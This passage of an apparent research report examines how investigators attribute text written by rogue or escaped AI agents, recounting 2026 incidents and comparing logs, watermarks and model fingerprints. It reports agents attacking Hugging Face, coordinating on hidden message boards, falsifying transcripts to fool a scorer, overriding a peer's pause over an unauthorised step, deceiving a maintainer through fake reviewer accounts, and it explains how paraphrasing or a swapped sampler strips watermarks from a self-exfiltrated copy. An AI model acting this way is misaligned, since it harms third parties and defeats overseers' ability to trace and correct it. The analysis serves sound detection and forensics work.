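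Support for logs comes partly from people interested in attribution. Chocron and colleagues say that a victim needs to find the account behind an agent, whereas watermarks show only which model wrote a text. They propose that an authorised investigator put distinctive content where the agent will read it, then ask AI companies to search their logs for it. In the second LessWrong thread, a commenter suggested that companies keep a searchable index of everything their models write, and estimated that five years of storage would add at most half to the cost of generating the text. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, in the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch, recommends strict access controls and continuous monitoring of what agents do. None of these sources compares the whole programme with investment in watermarks, so the claim about priorities is an inference from their separate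 arguments.

Work at the source can't help with a copy that has already escaped, and Chocron and colleagues explicitly leave out agents whose models run entirely on hardware that the operator controls. The source may also be several organisations. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* traces responsibility for a harmful action through the developer, the operator, the user, the agent and its tools, and warns that attackers can deliberately spread responsibility along this chain. An agent that hides its actions by routing them through three services leaves part of the trail in each service's records. If a company wants to keep an incident quiet, better logs help the public only if someone outside the company can demand to see them.

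### Where the views part

These positions are partly compatible. A watermark match could tell a victim which company to contact, and the company could then search its logs for the account. But they make different predictions about how often that would happen and what else would be needed. The main disagreements come down to six questions:

1. **What did investigators of the 2026 agent incidents lack?** If they had suspicious text and couldn't tell whose model wrote it, watermarks would have helped. If they already knew the source but missed warnings or lacked access to records, the money is better spent elsewhere.
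2. **Can anyone still recognise a stolen copy when the thief controls the sampler?** The answer depends on whether developers can put a lasting mark in the weights themselves, or find natural traits that survive further training.
3. **How much of a mark survives when another model rewrites the text?** It also matters whether misbehaving agents actually try to remove marks, since a mark that is easy to remove can still catch an agent that never tries.
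4. **Does knowing who wrote a message help an overseer notice or read a hidden one?** For agents on one company's servers, the logs often name the author already.
5. **Can checks on a server's output catch weights leaving in ordinary answers without too many false alarms?** Even a very good check would be less valuable if a model could easily send its weights out by another route.
6. **Can marks or credentials tell apart many agents that share one model?** To be useful against collusion, they would have to keep working when an agent, or whoever stores the logs, is dishonest.

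## What investigators of the 2026 agent incidents lacked

Between May and July 2026, AI agents left tens of thousands of messages in places where nobody had meant them to write. Developers could identify their own agents within about a day of looking, because they had the logs, but they looked late or kept quiet about what they found. Outside investigators had the text but no logs, and in September they still couldn't name the company behind much of it. Watermarks could have helped mainly these outsiders, but the models involved almost certainly had none.

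### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its security system uses a language model to separate real warning signs from daily noise, and several signs together pointed to an intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyze the log with commercial models, which refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to an open model on Hugging Face's own computers. AI agents read the log and within hours produced a timeline and a list of affected credentials, which would usually have taken days.

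The log showed that AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, but not which model they ran on. Hugging Face thought it could be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open model that had none.

OpenAI hadn't made the connection either. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests involving its package store, and staff linked them to one of the company's security tests but not to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders made that link on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.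 OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

The two companies therefore solved the case by comparing credentials, an account and a server name, without needing to analyse how the agents wrote.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the attack. An agent left the first note for other agents on May 12, asking for a missing file. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, along with some forbidden internet access. The June 27 alert also led responders to the board, and they let the test continue. By July 4, the agents had overloaded the package store and taken it offline. Responders rebuilt it, which also wiped the board, but the people leading that response didn't realise the board existed or why it mattered. Tests resumed on July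 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

OpenAI also had software that reads agents' written reasoning and raises an alarm, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. Still, the reasoning was often blatant. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this was arguably unauthorised.

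Reconstructing the events took much longer than identifying the company. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 worth of AI services, mostly because there was so much to read. They could tell which agent started the main board and who gave orders to whom, but not why so many agents stopped early on July 12. They also knew that agents had used smaller boards outside their main dataset. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though METR says the account omits nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it.

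### The German wiki

The agents posted publicly on DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki, but outsiders took about three months to recognise the agents' activity. The wiki had received only 20 edits in a decade. Agents first managed to post there on May 24, and a human moderator cleaned up the posts as spam on June 2. In the week from June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits, mostly to share answers to timed research questions.

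Outside researchers discovered the activity in late August, according to TechSpot. Willison (2026) says in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they found it through an open-ended search with the AI model Kimi. The researchers recovered about 18,000 posts from the wiki's edit history and published them on September 4.

Investigators relied on circumstantial evidence to attribute the agents to OpenAI. The agents said they were OpenAI's, but anyone could have written that. Their network addresses helped little because some posts came through rented cloud machines or Tor, a service that hides a visitor's location. The wiki's visitor records were more useful. Addresses linked to OpenAI first visited on June 21, collusion.wiki reports, and the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day. On June 26, 33 such addresses visited. The researchers concluded that OpenAI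 had found the board and probably shut the activity down.

Outsiders lacked a company willing to tell them what it knew. OpenAI later acknowledged the wiki. If its staff did find it on June 21, that was four weeks after the first successful post and eleven weeks before the public learned of it. The reports OpenAI and METR published in August covered the Hugging Face attack but didn't explicitly mention the wiki.

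Even after OpenAI's acknowledgement, the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents were in training or taking a test, because they had the posts but not the reasoning behind them. Willison's biggest open question was how the agents had settled on such an obscure site. A few deleted pages are permanently lost because the wiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters.

### Sites that nobody could attribute

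Volunteers were finding more sites within hours of the wiki report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published posts to his own AI agent. He told it to search the web for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. Swarmchasers, a group he belongs to on the chat service Discord, soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class.

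Most of these finds consisted of only a few posts, and many had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read everything the agents had posted, but on most of the new sites they could not tell who was running the agents.

Other investigations more confidently linked the activity to OpenAI. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cited six independent investigations and data Reuters had reviewed, which linked OpenAI's agents to more than ten previously undisclosed sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gave a slightly higher number. These lists probably overlap with the Swarmchasers' list. The disagreement may also reflect different standards of proof, because matching names and phrases suggest that the same kind of agent was at work but don't prove whose computers it ran on. OpenAI had acknowledged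 only the German wiki when Axios published its article.

By November, the activity looked easier to trace. In *The Great Escape*, an analysis from Cisco's security research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) calls the OpenAI-linked activity "fully traceable through public records". The agents had used public services as makeshift infrastructure, and those services kept records. The agents also regularly labelled themselves, which showed how they had divided up the work.

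Fetterman's claim is about reconstructing what agents did when a link to OpenAI was already known. Someone who finds five strange posts on a chemistry wiki may still be unable to work out which company to contact. He also warns that human attackers who run groups of agents mostly use their own infrastructure, which leaves fewer of these traces. An escaped model on rented machines might also leave fewer.

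### Invented reviewers in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute had no attribution problem because it ran the agents itself. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper on a cybersecurity test that ran from July 25 to 28. In 122 attempts at two challenges, the institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute had published an account by August 5, eight days after the test ended, and said that to its knowledge nobody had been harmed.

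The people the agents targeted had much less information. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes an agent that tried to get a software developer to accept a harmful code change. It posted comments from several fake accounts to make it look as if independent users had reviewed and approved the change, and it sent the developer five emails. When a real person questioned one of the posts, the agent edited it to hide the harmful part. In another attempt, an agent signed with a Danish name because the project's maintainer spoke Danish. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the maintainer rejected the code.

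A maintainer in this position is arguing with people who don't exist. To recognize the deception, the maintainer needs to know that the friendly reviewers are all one agent. Knowing which company trained the model matters much less at that point, though it would help with a complaint afterwards.

### Readable messages and false records

The agents wrote in ordinary words, so steganography wasn't what held these investigations back. The words were often joined by underscores because messages on OpenAI's board were folder names. The agents also developed some jargon. An agent called itself "poisoned" if it had already seen the answer to its task illegitimately, because it expected the scoring system to disqualify it. Agents used "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared work. An outsider could learn this vocabulary in an afternoon but would need far longer to read the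 more than 70,000 messages and files.

The falsified logs were a more serious problem. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and more than 15% of the assignments it gave out were about manipulating these records. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found their answers. In every case METR saw, they were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators.

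The investigators' work was easier than it might have been because the agents didn't seem interested in changing the record of their own reasoning. A false command could therefore appear next to an honest explanation of why the agent had falsified it. By July 13, the agents also hadn't found a way to edit older records. An AI system trying to deceive people would have good reason to tamper with both.

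The names on the messages weren't reliable evidence either. Agents made up their own names, and the shared credentials for the package store didn't tie a name to a particular run. Agents on the German wiki impersonated its moderators. On OpenAI's board, one agent had paused because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. A cryptographic signature could have shown which agent sent that message, but not whether that agent was authorised to give the order.

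### Would a watermark have been there at all?

Investigators of the 2026 agent incidents almost certainly had no text watermarks to work with. All the clearly dated activity took place between May and July, before Anthropic introduced its text watermark in August and OpenAI introduced its own in October. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was also an internal research prototype, which OpenAI tested without the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI's summary of the incident discusses at length the protections that were missing and the ones it is adding, and neither group includes text watermarks.

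If the incident happened again today, the text might still be unmarked, because the rollouts both companies describe don't cover an unreleased model in an internal test. A company could mark text from its internal tests too, which raises the question of what would have changed if OpenAI had done so.

The Hugging Face attack is probably the best case for watermarks from the whole affair. A match there could have saved up to four days. The attack was over by July 13, but the agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster on July 19. If Hugging Face had been able to tell OpenAI on July 17 that its models were responsible, OpenAI would have had two days to stop them.

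Most of the text Hugging Face had was commands and scripts, which are hard to watermark. The conversational messages were on OpenAI's server, and OpenAI already knew whose agents had written them. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of OpenAI's package server. If Hugging Face had that name by July 17, a phone call about it would have worked as well as a watermark match and required no new technology.

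On the German wiki, a match would have supported the agents' claim to be OpenAI's. The researchers had other evidence for this, and OpenAI eventually confirmed it. The maintainer in the British test might have learned that several supposedly independent reviewers had used the same company's model. That is suspicious, but many real programmers use the same model to polish their comments.

The Swarmchasers could have gained the most from watermarks. They had suspicious text but no logs and no company to contact, which is the situation watermarks suit best. However, they often had very little text, which would have made a watermark harder to detect.

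### Adding up short posts

Many of the agents' messages were too short to test individually. The "GO" message is an extreme case, since one word can't carry a detectable watermark. A typical warning on the German wiki used 18 words, including the name of a backup page, to tell other agents that a moderator was deleting pages and where to find the backup.

An investigator can get around this by testing many posts together. A single 50-token post that is 60% green under a company's key has a z score of only about 1.4, which is far too weak to name anyone. Twenty such posts together have 1,000 tokens, of which 600 are green where chance would give 500. The typical chance fluctuation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 15.8, so

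z = (600 − 500) / 15.8 ≈ 6.3

Unmarked text would score that high less than once in a billion tries. The companies' own watermarks use different scores, but pooling helps them in the same way.

The calculation assumes that the posts belong together. The investigator must group them on other evidence, such as a shared name or page, before looking at the scores. Someone who picked the twenty posts with the highest green shares out of thousands would get a high score even from unmarked text. A wrong grouping can also weaken the result. If people wrote ten of the twenty posts, the overall green share drops to about 55% and z to about 3.2.

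It also assumes that the posts are independent. Agents reused phrases and made backup copies of pages, and a copy adds no new evidence. If an unmarked post happens to have 30 green tokens out of 50, twenty copies of it also give 600 out of 1,000. The detector therefore has to count repeated passages only once.

The 60% share of green tokens is probably too high for these messages, because many consisted largely of agents' names, task numbers and answers, which a model has almost no freedom to write differently. If only 53% of the tokens were green, twenty posts would give a z-score of 1.9, and reaching 6.3 would take about 220 posts.

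Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 different self-given names on the wiki, or about five posts per name. At 50 tokens a post and 60% green tokens, pooling five posts gives a z-score of about 3.2, which unmarked text reaches about once in 1,300 tries. Testing every name separately would therefore produce about three matches by chance, even if no posts were marked.

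Pooling the entire wiki would make the test much more powerful. If the posts averaged 50 tokens, the pool would hold 900,000 tokens, and even a green share of 51% would give a z of about 19. With that many tokens, small flaws in the test, such as a key that happens to favour common English words, become a bigger concern than chance. The investigator would want to check the same key on ordinary wiki pages first.

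Five posts could be enough to give the Swarmchasers a useful lead on their small finds, even if the volunteers tried ten companies' keys. A match would justify asking the matching company to search its logs, though it wouldn't be proof. The volunteers would also need access to the detectors, which Anthropic and OpenAI currently give only to approved applicants.

### Searching the web for marked text

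All of this starts with text that someone already finds suspicious. A scan of the whole web, or even of one busy forum, would turn up too many false alarms and too much text from innocent customers to be useful. At a 1% false positive rate, a billion unmarked pages would produce ten million false alarms, and the German wiki's 18,000 posts would be lost among them.

A stricter test can solve part of this. At the threshold of 6.3 from the pooling example, a billion unmarked pages should produce less than one false alarm if the key works as claimed. But a page then needs around 1,000 tokens of marked text at 60% green before the detector can flag it, so the detector would miss most short messages.

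No detection threshold can filter out innocent uses of the same model. If ordinary customers have used it to write ten million other pages, a perfect detector would flag those pages as well as all 18,000 rogue posts, and only about one flag in 560 would lead to a rogue agent. Somebody would still have to read the flagged pages and decide which ones look strange.

Wiedermann-Möller's search worked better because he looked for something ordinary customers rarely do, which is sign a chemistry wiki with the name of an automated test run. His method needs a first example to copy from and would fail against agents that chose plainer names, but neither problem stopped him in this case.

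A watermark could be just as specific if a company gave its internal research models a separate key. Those models have no customers, so their mark should never appear on the public web except in text that staff had published. Any other match would be a reason for alarm, and the company could scan public wikis for the mark automatically. This is an inference from how watermarks work, and it depends on the agents leaving enough unaltered text in one place. The company whose agents had misbehaved would also still hold the key. OpenAI seems to have known about the German wiki for eleven weeks without telling the public, so an internal alarm would have helped outsiders only if someone else could run the test or the company had to report the result.

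## Whether a stolen copy can still be recognised

A developer can watermark everything its models write on its own servers and still find no watermark in the text of a stolen copy. The watermark comes from the sampler, which isn't in the weights file. Any free program that runs language models can supply a sampler that adds no watermark.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) describes the same problem for open models, whose developers publish the weights. An escaped model is in the same position as someone who has downloaded an open one. Its text would carry the mark only if it also took the developer's sampling code and key and kept using them, which a copy in hiding would have little reason to do.

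When Anthropic writes that watermarking "will be applied at the model level", it means that the mark will be present whichever Claude product the text comes from, as the rest of the sentence explains. It doesn't mean that the mark is in the weights. A caveat on the same page suggests that the mark is applied by the sampler, because the settings that can make it unreliable on six older models are temperature, top_k and top_p, which all control sampling. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less common, top_k restricts the sampler to the k most likely tokens, and top_p restricts it to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Changing these settings doesn't change the weights.

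Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which works through the sampler, so a stolen copy of Claude with an ordinary sampler should write unmarked text. The caveat that the watermark can weaken at unusual settings doesn't by itself prove that the mark is in the sampler, because a mark in the weights could also weaken at those settings.

### Marks built into the weights

A developer can instead alter the weights so that the model's own probabilities carry the pattern, whatever sampler someone uses. Most research on this concerns open models, but a stolen model poses nearly the same problem.

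One way to keep a stolen copy recognisable is to train the model itself to imitate a watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tested this with two copies of the same model. One copy, the "teacher", has an ordinary sampler watermark. The other, the "student", either trains on watermarked text from the teacher or learns to match the teacher's probabilities after the watermark has shifted them. With a green-list watermark, the student learns to favour the tokens that would be green after the preceding one, though it never sees the key. The developer can then run the ordinary detector, which counts green tokens and needs the key and a text but no access to the suspect model.

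Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, skip the training. The developer draws a small random number for every weight in one layer of the model and adds it to that weight. The list of random numbers is the key. To test a text, the developer calculates how each of those weights in the original model would have to move to make the text more probable, and checks whether these directions line up with the secret numbers:

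ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the list of secret numbers and σ is their typical size. The list g gives, for each weight, how quickly the log-probability of the text rises as that weight increases. The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖g‖ is the overall size of g. For any text written independently of the key, by a person or by another model, ψ behaves like the z score for green lists and exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time. The marked model tends to write text that the added secret numbers made more likely, so its text scores higher. This test also works on text alone, but the developer needs the original weights and far more computing than counting green tokens does. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) strengthens the mark by training the model further with ψ as a reward, while a second term in the training maintains the quality of the writing.

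Gloaguen and colleagues put both kinds of mark into Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and then made changes to the weights that users of open models often make. The table gives the share of 200-token passages that the detectors still caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Change to the weights | Imitated green-list mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
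| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 2,500 steps of training on maths problems | 55% | 66% |
| 2,500 steps of training on general web text | 22% | 29% |

These results are more encouraging for escaped copies than for open models. A copy that has to fit on cheap rented hardware may well need compression, which barely weakens the mark. Further training weakens it most, but a copy doesn't need further training to keep running, though a human thief might need it to sell a specialised service.

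Work from 2026 confirms that marks are most vulnerable to further training. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) trained marked versions of a newer Llama model on German or maths. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on text like the training data, and to between 28% and 40% on other text. Their method simulates merges while the model learns the mark, and raised detection after merging by up to 51 percentage points. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that its mark survives maths training better than earlier schemes do, but the higher of its two detection figures still fell from 70% after 300 steps to 37% after 1,500.

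In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) build a set of green lists into the model's last layer, and the meaning of the text so far determines which list applies. After they trained the marked model to follow instructions, they could still detect the mark in every news-style passage but in only about 70% of its answers to instructions. An email reply is more like an answer to an instruction than a news passage. Their test compares how probable the text is under the marked weights and under the original ones, so the developer has to keep the originals, and keep them private because anyone with both versions could work out the mark. GaussMark's test needs the originals too. A developer would therefore want to store the originals well away from the marked version, since a thief could otherwise take the originals instead.

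Pooling passages helps even when the detection rate is 22%, as it does with short posts. An investigator with 50 separate passages from the copy would expect about 11 flags at that rate, compared with two or three from unmarked text. Unmarked text would produce 11 or more flags by chance in about one of every 34,000 sets of 50 passages. These figures assume that the passages are independent and that the detector's real false positive rate matches the advertised 5%.

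These experiments used models with at most about eight billion weights. Developers could mark a model's weights, but only before the model is stolen.

### Questions with planted answers

A developer can also train a model to give unusual answers to a secret list of questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, give the example "What is the official language of Germany?" Most models would answer "German", but the fingerprinted model answers "Deutsch". The planted answer has to be rare in other models, but not so strange that learning it damages the fingerprinted model. Nasery and colleagues therefore exclude the most likely answers, which together have about 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random.

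To test a suspect model, the developer asks the questions and counts the matches. Because the developer chose each answer at random from three, a model without the fingerprints should match at most a third of them on average, whatever its habits. If the developer asks M questions, chooses each answer from k options and gets m matches, then

false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With 100 questions, three options and 60 matches, the bound is about one in 1.5 million.

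The fingerprints survive ordinary training better than most of the watermarks. Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 of them in a Llama model with eight billion weights and trained it further on a standard set of instructions, and 77% of the fingerprints still worked. When they planted 8,192, more than 60% survived. The developer doesn't need the suspect model's weights to check for fingerprints, but somebody has to be able to ask the model questions and see its answers. Whoever runs the model may notice a question and block it, so Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, each question works only once.

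*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues) addresses a thief who trains the model to forget the questions used to identify it, or alters its answers before anyone sees them. The method uses a secret key to scramble chosen passages and trains the model to turn them back into plain text. The check accepts a close match, and an error-correcting code can recover a partly altered answer. Under such attacks, the success rate of earlier fingerprints fell to 0%, while iSeal's stayed at 100% on 12 models.

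Both papers address cases where a person or company runs a stolen model as a service. In self-exfiltration, the model being tested has copied itself out and may deliberately fail the test. A question about Germany could pass as ordinary conversation, but a scrambled passage would look much more like a test, and a model trying to avoid recognition could decline to answer it.

### Recognising a model by its habits

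Models also have writing patterns that nobody deliberately added. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested whether a model could be identified through ordinary conversation alone. A "detective" agent chatted with agents built on six known models, under 40 different sets of hidden instructions and on 70 topics such as customer support and negotiation. A fairly simple classifier then learned to tell the models apart by their words, character patterns, punctuation and sentence lengths. It identified the right model 98% of the time after a few turns, compared with about 17% for guessing. It also distinguished the small and large versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS with 95% accuracy.

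The classifier was choosing from a list of only six models, and if the real model isn't on the list, it still names one that is. White and colleagues also needed roughly 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and instructions. A developer could easily produce these for its own models, including unreleased ones, but an outsider couldn't do so for a model that has never been public. The researchers also varied the instructions but not the weights, so the 98% doesn't show how well the habits survive further training.

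White and colleagues built a second tool that needs no list. It estimates whether the same agent, with the same model and hidden instructions, took part in two conversations. Given one same-agent pair and one different-agent pair, it scored the same-agent pair higher 77% of the time. With 50 conversations from each agent, this rose to 94%, and the tool could catch 76% of same-agent pairs while wrongly matching 7% of different-agent pairs. That is accurate enough to provide a lead, but not to support an accusation. The tool could help show that two mailboxes belong to one escaped copy, but not which company the copy came from.

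An agent's actions can also reveal which model it runs on. *AgentTrace* (2026) identifies models by how they recover when a command fails. Models from the same family often fail in the same way but take different steps to repair the error. These steps distinguished Llama 3 models of different sizes with 93% accuracy, and Qwen 2.5 models with 97%. An investigator can use this method only if they can see the agent's commands. The company renting out the server may have that access, but someone who only receives an email from the agent doesn't.

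### When text can't identify a model

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024; published in *PLOS Complex Systems* in 2026) that even an unlimited amount of text often isn't enough to identify the model that wrote it. They imagine an observer who reads a growing list of a model's outputs and must eventually settle permanently on the right model. The list eventually includes every text the model could write, but an adversary chooses the order and how often each text appears.

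Under these rules, the observer can succeed if there are finitely many candidate models and they differ in what they can write. With infinitely many candidates, success may be impossible, because for any finite set of texts, someone could in principle have trained a narrower model that writes exactly those texts. Success may also be impossible with only two candidates if both can write the same things and differ only in how often they do.

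Cebrian and colleagues prove this last point with two toy models that write only strings of the letter x. One writes a single x with probability 3/8, the other with probability 5/8. Both can write strings of every length, so if an adversary shows each string once, the observer cannot tell which model wrote them.

In ordinary sampling these two models are easy to tell apart. In 100 outputs, one should write about 38 single x's and the other about 63, while chance typically shifts the count by only about five. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that frequencies could identify the model if the samples came from its own distribution. But their rules discard the frequencies, which are what watermark detectors and style classifiers use, so the unlimited data they call the most favourable setting for defenders is most favourable only in quantity.

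The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the 98% result. But it does describe a real danger if the copy is trying to hide, because a copy that chooses its words to resemble another model is acting as the adversary. Large models can write almost anything, so no single email could rule out another author.

Cebrian and colleagues are also concerned about the number of models that could have produced a text. Using a January 2025 catalogue of 359 models and 112 datasets, they count more than 30,000 possible variants if each open model is trained on at most one extra dataset, and the total doubles about every six months. Most of these variants are possible combinations that may never have been built. A developer looking for its own stolen model also has a much easier task, because it only needs to know whether the text came from one of its models. Secret marks and planted answers help with this,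 and Cebrian and colleagues list fingerprinting among the ways forward.

### A copy that answers email

Suppose a model has copied itself to rented servers and pays for them by answering customer email for small businesses. The copy publishes only a one-page website, so a web search for marked text would never find it. The hosting company becomes suspicious of the copy's payments and calls in an investigator, who collects 40 of its emails from their recipients. At 100 tokens each, the emails total 4,000 tokens.

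| Evidence | Does it apply here? | Does it separate the copy from the authorised model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler watermark | Only through its absence | Yes, if the developer marks all its text |
| Mark in the weights | Yes, if the developer added one before the theft | Not by itself |
| Planted questions | Yes, if the copy answers them | Not by itself |
| Conversational style | Yes, if the right model is on the list | Not by itself |
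| Reaction to failed commands | Only if the host can see the commands | Not by itself |

The missing watermark can help show where the emails came from. If the developer's servers produced text with 60% green tokens, 4,000 tokens would give a z score of about 12.6, and even 53% would give 3.8. A score near zero would therefore suggest that the emails didn't come straight from those servers. If the emails also carried a mark from the weights, the most likely explanation would be a copy running somewhere else. This is an inference from how the two kinds of mark work, and a developer would first have to check that they don't interfere with each other. The reasoning also fails for a company like OpenAI, which leaves much of its authorised text unmarked.

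The investigator could also write to the copy as a customer. Asking 100 planted questions would look strange, but 20 spread over a few weeks might not. If 15 of the 20 answers matched, the chance of a false positive would be at most about one in 1,000. But the copy might reply that it only handles invoices, or answer in a full sentence without the planted word. A style classifier could also use the replies, and would work better with a longer conversation. In one of White and colleagues' tests, their matching tool scored 0.87 with three turns of conversation and 0.69 with only the first, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

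A match on the planted questions or on style could still have an innocent explanation. Someone may have built an email assistant on the developer's ordinary service, and that assistant would give the same answers in the same style. The investigator can check this by planting an unusual phrase in an email and then running the log search that Chocron and colleagues propose. If the phrase never reached the developer's servers but the reply matches the developer's model, the model is probably running elsewhere. The search would also have to cover the cloud companies that offer the model and the developer's own internal tests.

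None of these methods can distinguish an escaped copy from one that a person stole. Both have the same weights, so they have the same marks, planted answers and habits. The developer could plant different questions in each copy of the model it keeps or shares, as Nasery and colleagues suggest for models with several hosts. A match would then show which copy had leaked, but not whether a person or the model had sent it out.

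To tell whether the model stole itself or a person took it, the investigator needs other evidence: who rented the servers, whether anyone logs in to them, what instructions the copy runs under, and what the developer's records show about how the file left. The hosting company can shut the servers down without knowing which happened, but the developer needs to find out, because if the model stole itself, the developer is probably still running the same model for its customers.

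## Whether a mark survives rewriting by another model

An agent running on its developer's servers can't swap the sampler, as a stolen copy can, but it can have a second model paraphrase its text. The second model picks every token of the new version, so the result carries that model's mark, or no mark if it doesn't have one. Translating or summarising a text has the same effect, and a summary also leaves less text to test.

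Investigators can sometimes still trace text after a second model rewrites it. If the second model belongs to the same company and uses the same key, the new version carries the same mark as the original. If it belongs to another company, a match identifies that company instead of the first one. However, the second company's server received the original text with the request, and the company can use its logs to identify the account that sent it. An investigator who obtains the original can test it for the first company's mark. Tracing is much harder if the agent runs an open model on a machine it controls, because the original may then exist only on that machine.

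### How much editing a mark can take

Each marked token depends on a short window of tokens just before it. If someone replaces a token, the detector loses that token's signal and also miscalculates the next few, because their windows have changed. If a share e of the tokens changes at random and the window is L tokens long, the share of tokens that still count is about

(1 − e)^(L+1)

With a window of three tokens and a quarter of the text replaced, the chance that a token and the three before it all survive is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. A high z score of 6 would fall to about 1.9.

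Detection rates fell similarly in OpenAI's own tests. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan Xiaoli 樊晓丽, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that OpenAI's detector caught 92% of unedited 400-token texts, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they replaced 25%.

Meta has compared several schemes, including its own TextSeal watermark and a successor, under the same edits. In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) took 200-token answers from an open model and either replaced tokens at random or had a small Llama model paraphrase the whole answer. They had to reimplement textGrain because OpenAI hadn't released its code. The table shows the share of answers each detector still caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

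| Scheme | Unedited | 10% replaced | 20% replaced | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal | 82% | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| textGrain (reimplemented) | 91% | 63% | 24% | 5% |
| TextSeal2 | 92% | 64% | 27% | 6% |

The differences between the schemes almost disappear after a paraphrase. The paraphrasing model had about three billion weights, so it could run on a good laptop. An agent can therefore remove its mark using a model less capable than itself.

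Detection after rewriting was somewhat better for longer texts. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested texts of about 360 tokens at the same false positive rate. The detector for a TextSeal-style mark missed only 7% of the texts after 10% of the words had been replaced, but 82% after a small model had rephrased them. Detectors for two versions of the green-list scheme missed 90% and 95% of the rephrased texts. The two studies used different models and settings, so length may not explain the whole difference.

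Pooling can still help an investigator who has many passages from one source. A 6% detection rate is 60 times the false positive rate, so 100 marked passages should produce about six flags after paraphrasing, while the chance of six or more flags from 100 unmarked passages is about one in a billion. If the detector's real false positive rate were ten times the advertised one, that chance would still be only about one in 1,900. The passages must be independent, and the agent's paraphraser must be no more thorough than the one in Meta's test. A model that changed nearly every phrase might leave no signal to pool.

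### Could a better watermark survive?

The schemes in these tests all depend on exact sequences of words. Researchers have also designed "semantic" watermarks, which tie the pattern to a text's meaning. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) say these resist attackers better but are harder to deploy because they need an extra model to encode the meaning.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that any design will solve the problem. The impossibility proof that Harel-Canada and colleagues dispute comes from *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023). It rules out "strong" watermarks, which an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without making the text significantly worse, under two assumptions:

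1. **The attacker can judge quality.** Given a request and a possible response, the attacker can tell whether the response is as good as the original.
2. **The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality.** A long enough series of these changes must also be able to reach nearly all the other good responses.

The proof starts from the set of all good responses to a request. Only a small share of them can carry the mark, since otherwise the detector would flag a lot of unmarked text. An attacker who keeps making small changes, and rejects any that lower the quality, eventually reaches a nearly random good response, which is very unlikely to carry the mark. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme, so a semantic watermark would be vulnerable too.

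Zhang and colleagues also tried this on three marking schemes with a small Llama model. The average z score for the green-list mark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, which is too low to show that a text is marked. GPT-4 rated the originals only slightly better than the edited texts, by 0.09 on a scale where 1 would mean it rated the original much better every time.

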